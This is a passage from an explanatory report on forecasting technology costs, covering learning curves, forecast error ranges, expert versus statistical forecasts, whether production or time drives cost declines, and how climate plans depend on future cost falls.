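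| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | So erratic that the team dropped it |

The last two formulas have more adjustable numbers than Wright's law, so they fit past data more closely. But some of what they fit is random variation, which distorts their forecasts.

The test also gave Wright's law an advantage over Moore's law, which needs only the date to predict cost. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, and the test used the actual production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

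Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest products to forecast.

Nagy and colleagues summarise their errors as 2.5% a year, but this figure describes the square root of the error on a logarithmic scale, so forecasts get worse much faster than it suggests. Their solar forecast shows the size of the errors more clearly. Using data from 1977 to 2009 and Moore's law, they projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21.

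The 2020 forecast was good for large solar plants but poor for home systems. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of power from industrial-scale systems at about two-thirds of the home figure, which implies 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 2 to 8. IRENA's world average for new large plants that year was 5.7 cents, or a little under 5 in 2009 dollars. Unsubsidised power from American home rooftops cost 15 to 23 cents according to Lazard, well above the top of the forecast range, because sales, permits and roof work were still expensive even though panels had become cheap.

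### Cost as a random walk

Nagy's team fitted a trend line and assumed that prices return to it after a shock. That worked well for solar. Panel prices had risen when materials became expensive in the years before 2009, so the forecast started well below the latest price. The rise soon passed, as the method assumed.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that shocks are permanent. In their model, a random walk with a trend, cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random amount, and the next year's change starts from the new cost. Their forecasts were more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead, but assuming permanent shocks isn't always better. Storage battery packs became 45% cheaper in 2025 and then 23% more expensive in 2026, when a forecaster who started from the 2025 price would have expected a further fall.

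The method needs three numbers from the price record. They are the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost (μ), the volatility, or standard deviation of those yearly changes (K), and the number of yearly changes on record (m). For a forecast τ years ahead:

median cost = today's cost × e^(μτ)

typical error in log cost = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ under the square root comes from shocks that accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year the forecast extends. With 33 years of data the two terms are equal 33 years ahead, but with five years of data they are equal only five years ahead.

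For solar modules up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond found a trend of −0.10 a year in the logarithm of the price, with a volatility of 0.15, based on 33 yearly changes. The median forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of the starting price. The typical error in the logarithm is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that far on each side, which is a factor of 2.9 in price, so it runs from 13% to 106% of the starting price.

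Even that range is too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond ran their backtest, the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicts, because one unusually good or bad year tends to bring another. They added a number, θ, for this persistence:

typical error = K × √([−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²))

A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors. The table applies both formulas to solar modules and gives prices as a percentage of the 2013 price.

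| Years ahead | Median | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 30–123% | 24–153% |
| 10 | 37% | 13–106% | 9–153% |
| 17 | 18% | 4–81% | 2–138% |

Under the wider forecast ranges, solar modules had about a one in twelve chance of costing more after ten years than at the start. Farmer and Lafond put that chance at about 5% for 2030, 17 years ahead.

Actual prices soon fell well below the median forecast. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the median forecast for 2019 was $0.45. The average module sold for $0.26 per watt in 2019, according to Glenk and colleagues, or about $0.24 in 2013 dollars, so the forecast was nearly twice the actual price. The actual price was still inside the forecast's 95% range of $0.16 to $1.27.

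Ranges this wide exclude very little, so one technology can't show whether they are the right width. Farmer and Lafond pooled 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from only six years of prices and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors were spread about as widely as the formula with θ predicts. This is good evidence, though weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because many of them overlap. They also chose θ to match the same errors. When they measured persistence directly in the price records, the average was only 0.25, which would have made the ranges too narrow.

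The pooled forecasts were not too pessimistic overall. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the trend implied. Solar panel costs fell faster than the trend implied, so they are a poor guide to how trend forecasts usually go wrong.

### Ranges for Wright's law

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law in the same way on 51 technologies. They made thousands of forecasts from short stretches of data, and simulated price histories to see how large the errors should be if the law were true. The actual errors were compatible with the simulated ones. Even with the true production figures, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, because production of most goods grows so steadily that knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

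For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 23%. They assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate, reaching 24 times its starting level in ten years. Their simplified error formula gives a median price by then of 30% of the starting price, with a 95% range from 9% to 97%.

That range leaves out a large source of error, because it treats future production as known. If cumulative production grew only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the median after ten years would be 55% of the starting price instead of 30%. Cumulative solar installations grew about ninefold between the end of 2016 and the end of 2025, not the roughly seventeenfold that the assumed rate would have given. Nobody has tested production forecasts nearly as thoroughly as cost forecasts. Way's group builds its forecasts of the energy transition on this cost-forecasting method.

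### Experts against formulas

Specialists might forecast better than a formula because they know about things that past prices don't yet reflect, such as a new manufacturing process. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested this by comparing expert elicitations with four statistical methods based on Wright's law or Moore's law. They used each approach to forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies from various starting years, up to ten years earlier.

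The statistical methods' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre involved in the study. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the outcome nine times out of ten, and the statistical ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both methods were still too pessimistic, with median forecasts higher than the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies.

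Six technologies is a small sample, and they were not independent. Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than forecast because policies and social and market forces were changing the whole energy sector at once. If so, the errors that the experts and the formulas made on five of the technologies may have had a single cause. 2019 was also a favourable year for clean energy. British and American offshore wind has since become more expensive, and a check in 2023 might have found some of the same forecasts too optimistic.

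Still, other evidence also shows that experts are overconfident. The first group of wind experts, for example, gave less than a one in ten chance to a fall in cost that happened within five years. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* pooled 16 surveys of 169 experts on nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture, and describes overconfidence as a persistent problem. It also reports that the choice of experts and the design of the questions can bias the answers. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the statistical ones.

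Researchers had expected the opposite bias in the central estimates, towards optimism, since people who work on a technology have reasons to promote it. In *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (2025), Trancik, Baker and colleagues discuss whether specialists might be too pessimistic. Specialists may see obstacles more clearly than the ways around them, and people are bad at imagining how small improvements add up. Reputation may matter too. The climate researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts who predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years risk getting "laughed out of the room".

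Experts have also been far too optimistic, so pessimism can't be the whole explanation. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Raising or lowering every expert estimate by a fixed percentage would therefore make some of them worse.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, proposed reducing overconfidence by having technical specialists work in several rounds with people who study policy, markets and how the public adopts new products, because events outside the laboratory often upset a forecast. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on these subjects gave wider ranges than those who were not. Forecasters are usually overconfident, so this is a change in the right direction, but nobody can tell whether the new ranges are the right width until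 the costs are known.

### Are the tests full of successes?

Statistical forecasts look good partly because the tests leave out technologies whose costs did not clearly fall. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 for this reason. They kept 39 chemicals but only four of the ten energy technologies (solar panels, wind turbines, geothermal power and solar thermal power). They dropped nuclear power, gas-fired power stations, gas pipelines, crude oil, petrol and Brazilian ethanol. A forecaster partway through those records couldn't have known which costs would clearly fall by the end.

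Farmer and Lafond could reply that nobody would use a falling trend to forecast a cost that isn't falling. They also repeatedly removed a random half of the 53 technologies, and the errors grew with time in the same way. But this test only compares sets of improving technologies, so it can't show how the method would do on the ones they had already excluded.

The formula's forecast range for nuclear power is too wide to be useful. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of American nuclear electricity rose about 13% a year, with a volatility of 22%, over 19 yearly changes. Even the simple formula, which produces narrower ranges, gives a median of 3.7 times the starting cost after ten years and a 95% range from 0.7 to 20 times.

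Nagy's test suffers less from this problem because the team used every record that covered at least ten years. Refined sugar was one of the easiest products to forecast, since a cost that hardly moves is easy to predict. Farmer and Lafond later dropped it because its cost had no clear downward trend. So the methods also work for products that don't get much cheaper, but they need a product that has been on sale for years.

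Most of the records also come from published studies of learning curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve that slopes neatly downwards. Lafond and colleagues warn that this creates a "strong sample bias". Geothermal power may be an example. Its cost falls by 5% a year with almost no noise in the test data, while Mueller and colleagues found that geothermal plants have become more expensive to build. Electricity and construction costs can move differently, but it would be unwise to put much weight on such a smooth record.

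### Which years should the trend come from?

A learning rate depends on the period a forecaster measures. Berkeley Lab, which ran the two wind surveys, estimated that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over the five years before the second survey, two to four times the long-term rate. The laboratory called the recent fall in cost a historical anomaly, and it was right to be cautious. Onshore wind capacity grew by a little over a third between 2021 and 2024. That growth would have cut the cost of wind power by about 20% at a learning rate of 40%, or by about 7% at a rate of 15%, but IRENA's average cost barely changed.

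For solar, forecasts based on the longer record were less accurate. Modules have had a learning rate of 39% since 2008, compared with about 20% before, so a forecaster who averaged the whole history expected prices to fall too slowly.

In Farmer and Lafond's tests, average forecast errors shrank steadily as they increased the history behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, about the most their data allowed. This is what one would expect if trends are mostly stable and short records mostly add noise.

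Some trends change for good, but forecasters usually recognise the change late. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching cargo into space, found a break around 2010, after which costs fell faster as launches accumulated. The study therefore uses growth in cargo since 2010 for its main projection, and tests periods of 10 and 30 years to see how much the choice matters. It had 15 years of launches since the break to draw on, whereas a forecaster in 2012 would have had only two.

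### Forecasting products with little history

New products are hard to forecast because they have few yearly cost changes to work from, and some, such as solid-state car batteries, have none. By the error formula, with a volatility of 15%, a ten-year forecast based on 33 yearly changes typically misses by a factor of about 1.7. With only five yearly changes, it typically misses by a factor of about 3.2, because the forecaster knows neither the trend nor the volatility well.

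Trancik and colleagues accept that the uncertainty sometimes can't be reliably quantified, and that forecasters should then not give a numerical forecast. They suggest that governments spread their money across all available technologies until they learn more. This is sensible for research grants, which are small, but harder to follow for factories and power plants that cost billions.

Where some information exists, Mueller and colleagues recommend asking experts narrower questions. For example, a chemist can estimate how much energy a carbon capture process wastes, and an engineering model can then convert that into a cost. Sievert's method follows the same principle by asking experts to rate how complex and customised each component is. Mueller and colleagues argue that experts judge such characteristics more reliably than future costs.

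### The electrolyser example

A forecast can still be wrong if forecasters apply a correct learning rate to the wrong thing. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) showed this with electrolysers. The stack, the part that splits the water, comes in two main types. Alkaline stacks use a liquid and cheap metals such as nickel, while PEM stacks use a membrane coated with platinum and iridium.

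By the end of 2024 the world had installed about 22.6 GW of alkaline electrolyzer stacks, nearly all in the chlorine industry, and 1.1 GW of PEM stacks. A forecaster could assume that building either type lowers the cost of both, or that each type gets cheaper only through its own production. Atouife and Jenkins think both assumptions are defensible, since the types do the same job but have different materials, factories and suppliers.

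At a learning rate of 20%, halving the cost of a PEM stack from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative capacity. That means reaching about 9 GW if the starting point is 1.1 GW, or about 200 GW if it is the combined 24 GW. The table gives the resulting totals, including what buyers would spend on stacks along the way.

| Target for a Western PEM stack | If both types learn together | If PEM learns separately |
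|---|---|---|
| $300 per kilowatt | About 200 GW and $60 billion | About 9 GW and $3 billion |
| $100 per kilowatt | 6,180 GW and over $890 billion | 287 GW and $41 billion |

The learning rate is the same throughout, but the cost of reaching the target differs about twentyfold. A government that assumed separate learning might judge PEM stacks worth subsidising, while one that assumed shared learning probably would not.

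Manufacturing knowledge may also fail to spread across borders. If Chinese and Western manufacturers learn separately, each group learns only from its own production, and bringing costs down everywhere takes more total investment. Trade barriers make this more likely, so industrial policy can change the learning curve ministers rely on.

The stack accounts for less than half the cost of a hydrogen plant. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for the rest, which includes pumps, tanks, design and construction, and they compare local with worldwide learning. The difference is about $215 per kilowatt by 2030 in the United States and negligible in China, where these costs are already low. When the uncertainty about stacks is included, the cost of American hydrogen could vary by about $0.75 per kilogram depending on the assumptions. Hydrogen from natural gas costs only about $1 per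 kilogram in the United States.

The twentyfold gap is probably an overestimate, because the comparison uses a 20% learning rate under both assumptions. Imagine that the price of PEM stacks had halved while PEM capacity grew 16-fold and combined capacity only doubled. A forecaster who counted PEM alone would see four doublings and calculate a learning rate of 16%, while one who counted both types would see one doubling and calculate 50%. Both rates fit the same price history, but each is valid only with the way of counting used to calculate it. A 20% rate borrowed from solar panels or batteries isn't matched to either way of counting, but electrolysers have too short a price record to provide a reliable rate of their own. Atouife and Jenkins therefore recommend running several versions of the learning curve, and they have published an online tool that lets users change the assumptions.

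## Does building more make a technology cheaper, or would its cost fall anyway?

A learning curve shows that cost fell as production grew, but not why. A government that subsidises an expensive technology is betting that production caused the fall. If cost would have fallen anyway, because of university research or progress in other industries, the government could have waited and paid less.

Suppose a device costs $100, and its price has been falling about 7% a year while cumulative production grew 25% a year. Wright's law with a learning rate of 20% and Moore's law both fit that record exactly. The table gives the price ten years later under each law if production growth stays the same, slows or speeds up.

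| Growth of cumulative production per year | Price if production drives cost | Price if time drives cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $85 | $49 |
| 25% | $49 | $49 |
| 50% | $27 | $49 |

Ministers deciding on a subsidy need to know which column is right, but the record covers only the middle row, where the columns match.

### Why price records rarely settle it

If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g from a starting level Z, it reaches Z × e^(gt) after t years. Putting that into Wright's law gives

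cost = a × (Z × e^(gt))^(−b) = (a × Z^(−b)) × e^(−bgt)

The part in brackets on the right is constant, so cost falls by the same percentage every year. This is Moore's law with a yearly rate of b × g. According to Lafond and colleagues, Sahal was the first to point this out, in 1979.

Cumulative production smooths out the swings in output that could help show whether cost falls faster in years of heavy building. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula showing that if output grows about 25% a year, growth in cumulative production varies only a third as much as growth in output. Cumulative production therefore tracks time so closely that it is hard to separate their effects in one equation, which helps explain why the formula that combined them was so erratic in Nagy's backtest.

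Controlling for other causes doesn't necessarily separate the effect of building more from the effect of time. Reichelstein and Sahoo used solar manufacturers' accounts for 2008 to 2013 to estimate a learning rate of 41% for core manufacturing costs, according to Glenk and colleagues. The rate was 38% after they allowed for factory size and the falling price of silicon, which suggests that those two factors didn't cause most of the fall in costs. But they didn't control for time, and in five years of rapid growth almost any steady improvement would have looked like learning.

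### Nordhaus's criticism

Cause can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, set out how this distorts learning rates. His model has two equations, with all changes in logarithms:

yearly fall in cost = h + b × growth of production

growth of production = d + ε × yearly fall in cost

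Here h is the fall that comes from outside causes, d is how fast demand would grow at a constant price, and ε is how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. When production grows steadily, cumulative production grows at the same rate. An analyst who credits the whole fall in cost to production will then find

measured b = (h + b × d) / (d + ε × h)

Suppose manufacturers learn nothing from production, so the true b, the percentage fall in cost for each 1% rise in cumulative production, is zero. Outside research cuts cost by 5% a year, demand would grow 10% a year at constant prices, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%. Production then grows 15% a year while cost falls 5%. The measured b is 0.33, which implies that cost falls 21% with each doubling of cumulative production, about the classic learning rate for solar modules.

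If the true learning rate were 10%, the analyst would measure 26%. A government that paid to double cumulative production would then expect the price to fall by about a quarter, but its purchases would lower it by only a tenth.

Outside forces can also raise costs, in which case h is negative and the measured learning rate is too low. This may explain some of the steep negative learning in American reactors, since safety rules multiplied while utilities were building. The usual size of the error can't be calculated from the model. To measure it, researchers need a product whose buyers ignored its price and whose production did not grow smoothly.

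### The wartime test

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production in the Second World War, when commanders ordered tanks and aircraft because they needed them. In March 1942 the War Production Board listed three criteria for placing contracts. Speed of delivery came first, and price was not included.

Production also rose and fell sharply. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back steeply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling throughout, which could reflect either growing production experience or the passage of time. But when output slows, cost should fall more slowly from month to month under Wright's law and at the same rate under Moore's law, so a statistical model can estimate the two effects separately.

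The team did this with three datasets. The monthly labour records for aircraft, ships and vehicles came partly from Ford's archive, and the early and late unit costs for military products came from a formerly secret handbook. The table gives the estimates as learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to production |
|---|---|---|---|
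| Labour per unit, 152 records | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices, seven army branches | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Ignoring time inflated the learning rate in all three, as Nordhaus's argument implies, and by more than 70% in two of them. But Lafond and colleagues conclude that production still contributed about as much as time to falling costs.

The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When the team allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of production disappeared, though the margin of error was wide. Products also varied widely, and the team had to estimate prewar production. With other plausible estimates, time often accounted for a larger share of the cost decline, but never more than about 70%.

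The method probably attributes a larger fall in labour per unit to time than would have happened without the war. In the first set of data, labour per unit fell about 2.2% a month, or roughly 23% a year, independently of how many units a factory had made. Few peacetime industries improve that fast. New machinery and federal research reached many factories at once, and the method counts such shared changes as time even where the war caused them. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product, so they couldn't separate the effect of research from the effects of time and production.

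It is also uncertain whether accumulated experience was what mattered. *Learning by necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that aircraft plants responded to surging orders by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism, mainly where capacity was tight. Mishina's 1999 study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed. If this were true generally, subsidies would cut costs only while orders kept growing, but Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern across their data.

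Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs for a few years. Solar manufacturers changed their cells, materials and machines many times over four decades, so the wartime shares can't simply be applied to solar.

### What made solar panels cheaper

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) wrote an equation for the cost of making a module and applied it to 1980, 2001 and 2012. They then divided the cost reduction among the equation's variables, using the logarithmic method that Ziegler's team later used for batteries. The cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

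| Change | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 | Share, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper glass, frames and other non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
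| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column mostly reflects the years before 2001, because its shares are based on the fall in dollars, which was $25 then and only $3 afterwards. The percentage falls were much closer, at 86% and 74%. Weighting the periods by these percentages would raise the share attributed to larger factories from 11% to about a fifth. A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

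The team then sorted the changes by the kind of effort behind them. Research and development accounted for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%.

Kavlak and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in solar costs came from policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power. They assumed that market growth drove all the savings from scale and learning by doing, and half of those from research, because private companies did about half of the research spending. This gives about 60%, or roughly a third if private research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely. The 60% assumes that firms would have done no research or expansion without subsidised customers, so it is better read as the share that market policy could have caused.

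They also estimate that up to 23% of the fall came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, for example, solar firms mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) identifies 81 innovations since 1970 and points to the benefits of advances in semiconductors and electronics. Most of the innovations came from other industries, according to pv magazine. This supports the view that part of the fall would have happened anyway, although solar firms still needed a reason to adopt the inventions.

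In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, the solar researcher Martin Green (2019) objected that the 2018 method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. One involved his former student Shi Zhengrong, who returned to China and founded Suntech, which became one of the world's largest panel makers. A cost equation can be used to estimate how much thinner wafers saved, but not whether anyone would have built the factories that cut them.

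### Who paid

The American government funded much of the early solar research, and Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. Germany then created the first really large market. A law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years, and consumers covered the cost through a charge on their electricity bills. From 2004 a small rooftop system earned 57.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly €11,000 over 20 years for each kilowatt of panels.

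Chinese local governments backed solar factories that produced for export. After the financial crisis, when many European governments removed their subsidies, Beijing created a home market to save the industry, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. Investors and lenders also paid, because manufacturers sold below cost for years, and Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013.

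*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared the 43 of 358 Chinese cities that had adopted solar subsidies by 2020 with others that had been on similar paths. Solar patents rose 64% more in the subsidised cities. The team attributes about half of the fall in solar prices to the city subsidies, based on a model of the whole industry, and estimates that each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, excluding any climate gains.

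The other half of the fall wasn't necessarily free, because it includes any reductions that German bill-payers and other governments paid for. The finding that research subsidies gave the best value also rests on the model alone, since no city offered them without production subsidies. These figures may miss a harm from cheap panels. According to *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), by the American think tank ITIF, the flood of Chinese panels undermined promising alternatives to the standard silicon design.

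Whether the cost would have fallen without a particular country's purchases also depends on that country's share of the market. At a learning rate of 20%, a country that buys 2% of the world's panels lowers their price by less than 1%, so it could wait and let others pay. Germany had about a third of the world's solar capacity at the end of 2012. If nobody had bought those panels, the same learning rate implies a price about 14% higher. If every country had waited, the price would have fallen much less.

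### Which explanation fits which products

The evidence that building more lowers costs is strongest for goods that factories make in rapidly growing numbers. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that battery costs fall 9.2% with each doubling of cumulative production, after accounting for industry-wide progress, economies of scale and material prices. This is about half the rate that simple learning curves give. But a subsidy that enlarges the market also leads to larger factories, so its full effect on cost should be greater than 9.2% per doubling.

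Estimates of what subsidies achieved depend a good deal on the learning rate. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) uses a battery learning rate of 18%. Its model estimates that without subsidies, Chinese electric-car sales in 2024 would have been 4.1 million if battery costs had fallen as fast as they did with subsidies, and 2.8 million if weaker sales had slowed the fall in costs. With a learning rate of 9.2%, the gap between these estimates would be smaller.

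Research matters more for products that are still expensive and rare. By the classification Kavlak's team used, research accounted for about 60% of the fall in solar module costs before 2001, and scale for about a fifth. Some technologies also improve a good deal before anyone sells them, so production can't have caused those gains. Waiting for such products to get cheaper is still a poor plan unless somebody is paying for the research.

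The case for waiting to build is strongest when a much larger industry is already improving the same parts or materials, as chip makers did for early solar firms. This no longer applied to solar by about 2006, when it began using more silicon than the chip industry.

There is little evidence that either building more or the passage of time makes large plants built on site cheaper. American reactors became more expensive over the years as utilities built more of them, which gives little reason to expect savings from waiting or from a large order. South Korea's reactors got cheaper, but time, repetition and good organisation all contributed, so their record doesn't settle the question.

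## How far can climate policy rely on future cost declines?

Most governments that promise net-zero emissions, meaning they remove as much carbon dioxide as they still emit, aim to reach them by 2050. Their plans depend on solar panels and batteries getting cheaper, as they have for decades, and on products that hardly anyone sells yet.

### How much plans already assume

In May 2021 the IEA published its first full route to net zero by 2050. Axios' *IEA* (2021) reported that most of the route's cuts up to 2030 came from technology already on sale, but almost half of those in 2050 came from technology still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Days earlier John Kerry, the American climate envoy, had caused a stir by telling the BBC that half of the cuts would come from technologies "we don't yet have", according to Grist's *New IEA report spells out what it'll take*. Kerry's wording was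 too loose, because prototypes of these technologies existed even though they were not yet on sale.

The share had fallen to about 35% by the IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023). Energy emissions were 37 billion tonnes in 2022. If nearly all of them must be eliminated, 35% is about 13 billion tonnes a year, slightly more than China emits.

The share fell because some technologies, such as the sodium-ion battery, had reached the market. But reaching the market doesn't make a product cheap or popular. Of the 640 technologies the IEA tracks, about 115 are on sale but hardly used, according to its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). Almost 80 of those have been on sale for more than five years. Around half involve hydrogen, carbon capture or the heating and insulation of buildings.

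Technologies that are not yet on sale also advance slowly. Of the almost 400 on the IEA's list, about 40% have moved a step closer to market since 2020, for example from large prototype to demonstration. At that pace, a technology takes roughly twelve years on average to move one step. A large prototype is two steps from the market, so a typical one today would go on sale around 2050, too late to help much with a 2050 target.

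Climate plans also rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Most long-range climate scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, energy and climate. Researchers use them to find low-cost ways to meet a climate target. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reported that every modelled route to 1.5°C of warming with little or no overshoot involved removing between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. Its 2022 report gave a range of 30 to 780 billion tonnes for one method alone, burning plants for energy and storing the carbon.

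The IEA has had to rely more on carbon removal in its scenarios as emissions have stayed high. In 2023 it published a "delayed action" case as a warning, in which the world would have to remove nearly 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in the second half of the century. In 2025 its main net-zero scenario needed nearly 4 billion tonnes a year by 2100, according to *What the IEA's new scenarios mean for the global climate*. Warming in that scenario peaks at about 1.65°C. The IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot* calls some reliance on removal "unavoidable", though it describes removal as expensive and unproven at scale. In the 2026 edition the peak is 1.7°C, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA* (Evans, 2026).

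Methods other than forestry removed about 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year worldwide in the early 2020s, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024). Reaching 4 billion tonnes a year would take a 3,000-fold increase, equivalent to growing 31% a year for 30 years. Solar power has grown faster than that over a 30-year period, but very few other energy technologies have.

### The case for trusting the trends

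In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer make the fullest case for building policy on cost trends. They divide technologies into two groups. Those in the larger group hardly get cheaper. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. In the smaller group, costs fall steadily, by about 10% a year for solar, wind and batteries.

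For solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, they use Wright's law with random yearly shocks, the method that Lafond's team tested on past data. They model fossil fuel prices as fluctuating but tending to return to a long-run average. They then simulate many possible futures to get a range of costs for each technology. If the world builds quickly, solar electricity in 2050 has a 95% chance of costing between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour. For oil, the range is $20 to $110 a barrel.

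They then work out the cost of the whole energy system along three pathways, all of which supply the same energy services, growing 2% a year:

- In the fast transition, solar, wind and batteries keep growing at a little below their long-run rates for about ten years, and electrolysers at their full current rate for twenty. Fossil fuels are nearly gone by around 2050.
- In the slow transition, growth drops at once and fossil fuels last until about 2070.
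- In the third pathway the energy system stays much as it is for decades.

Way and colleagues find that the fast transition has about an 80% chance of costing less than no transition. The expected saving up to 2070 is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%. The slow transition saves less because the world keeps paying for fuel for longer. A pathway that relies mainly on nuclear power costs about $25 trillion more than no transition.

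The poor record of the alternative, integrated assessment models, strengthens their case. They collected 2,905 projections, from nine of these models, for how fast the cost of solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual decline was 15% a year. A plant that cost $100 in 2010 would cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $20 at the actual rate.

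The study does not support a government plan to wait for prices to fall, because its forecasts assume that the world keeps building clean energy. Way and colleagues say that governments will probably have to require or subsidise clean energy for another decade to keep its growth on track.

### Weak points in the trend forecast

Electrolysers are the weakest part of the forecast. Their price record is short and erratic, and the team acknowledges that its test forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers than for the other technologies, though the forecast's wide uncertainty ranges allow for this. In the fast transition scenario, electrolysers make the fuel for long-term storage and for everything that is hard to run on electricity. Developers have since missed nearly all their project deadlines, and green hydrogen is still expensive.

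Most of the savings, however, come from solar panels, wind turbines and batteries in power and transport. Way and colleagues note that using gas instead of hydrogen in some places might be even cheaper, but would leave some emissions. If electrolysers stay expensive, the world could probably keep much of the saving but would not reach zero emissions.

Grid costs would have to rise a lot to cancel the savings from a fast transition. The team had no good record of past grid costs, so it assumed that each unit of grid would cost the same as now. In 2050 the fast transition needs $670 billion a year for networks, compared with $530 billion without a transition, but it is still $514 billion a year cheaper overall. If grid costs rose equally on both pathways, they would have to reach almost five times today's level to offset that saving. If they rose only on the fast pathway, a 77% increase would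 be enough, which could happen if crowded countries had to bury their cables. Time may be the bigger obstacle, since a new grid line can take more than a decade to complete, according to the IEA.

The cost of borrowing is harder to dismiss. The study forecasts the levelised cost of solar and wind power directly, so its trend includes the effect of falling interest rates over the years it covers. Rates have since risen. For a solar plant that lasts 25 years, a rise in the cost of borrowing from 4% to 8% makes the electricity about 46% more expensive, ignoring running costs. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, offsetting that increase would take 1.7 doublings. The team says its result holds at any reasonable discount rate, but it uses that rate to add up spending in different years, and the rate doesn't affect the interest a developer in Kenya or India pays.

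The 80% figure doesn't account for growth, which is the largest uncertainty. Solar output growth averaged 44% a year over the 30 years before the study. On the IEA's latest estimates, world solar capacity grew about 29% in 2025 and will grow about 19% in 2026. The world is therefore probably already falling behind the fast pathway, which under Wright's law would also mean smaller cost reductions.

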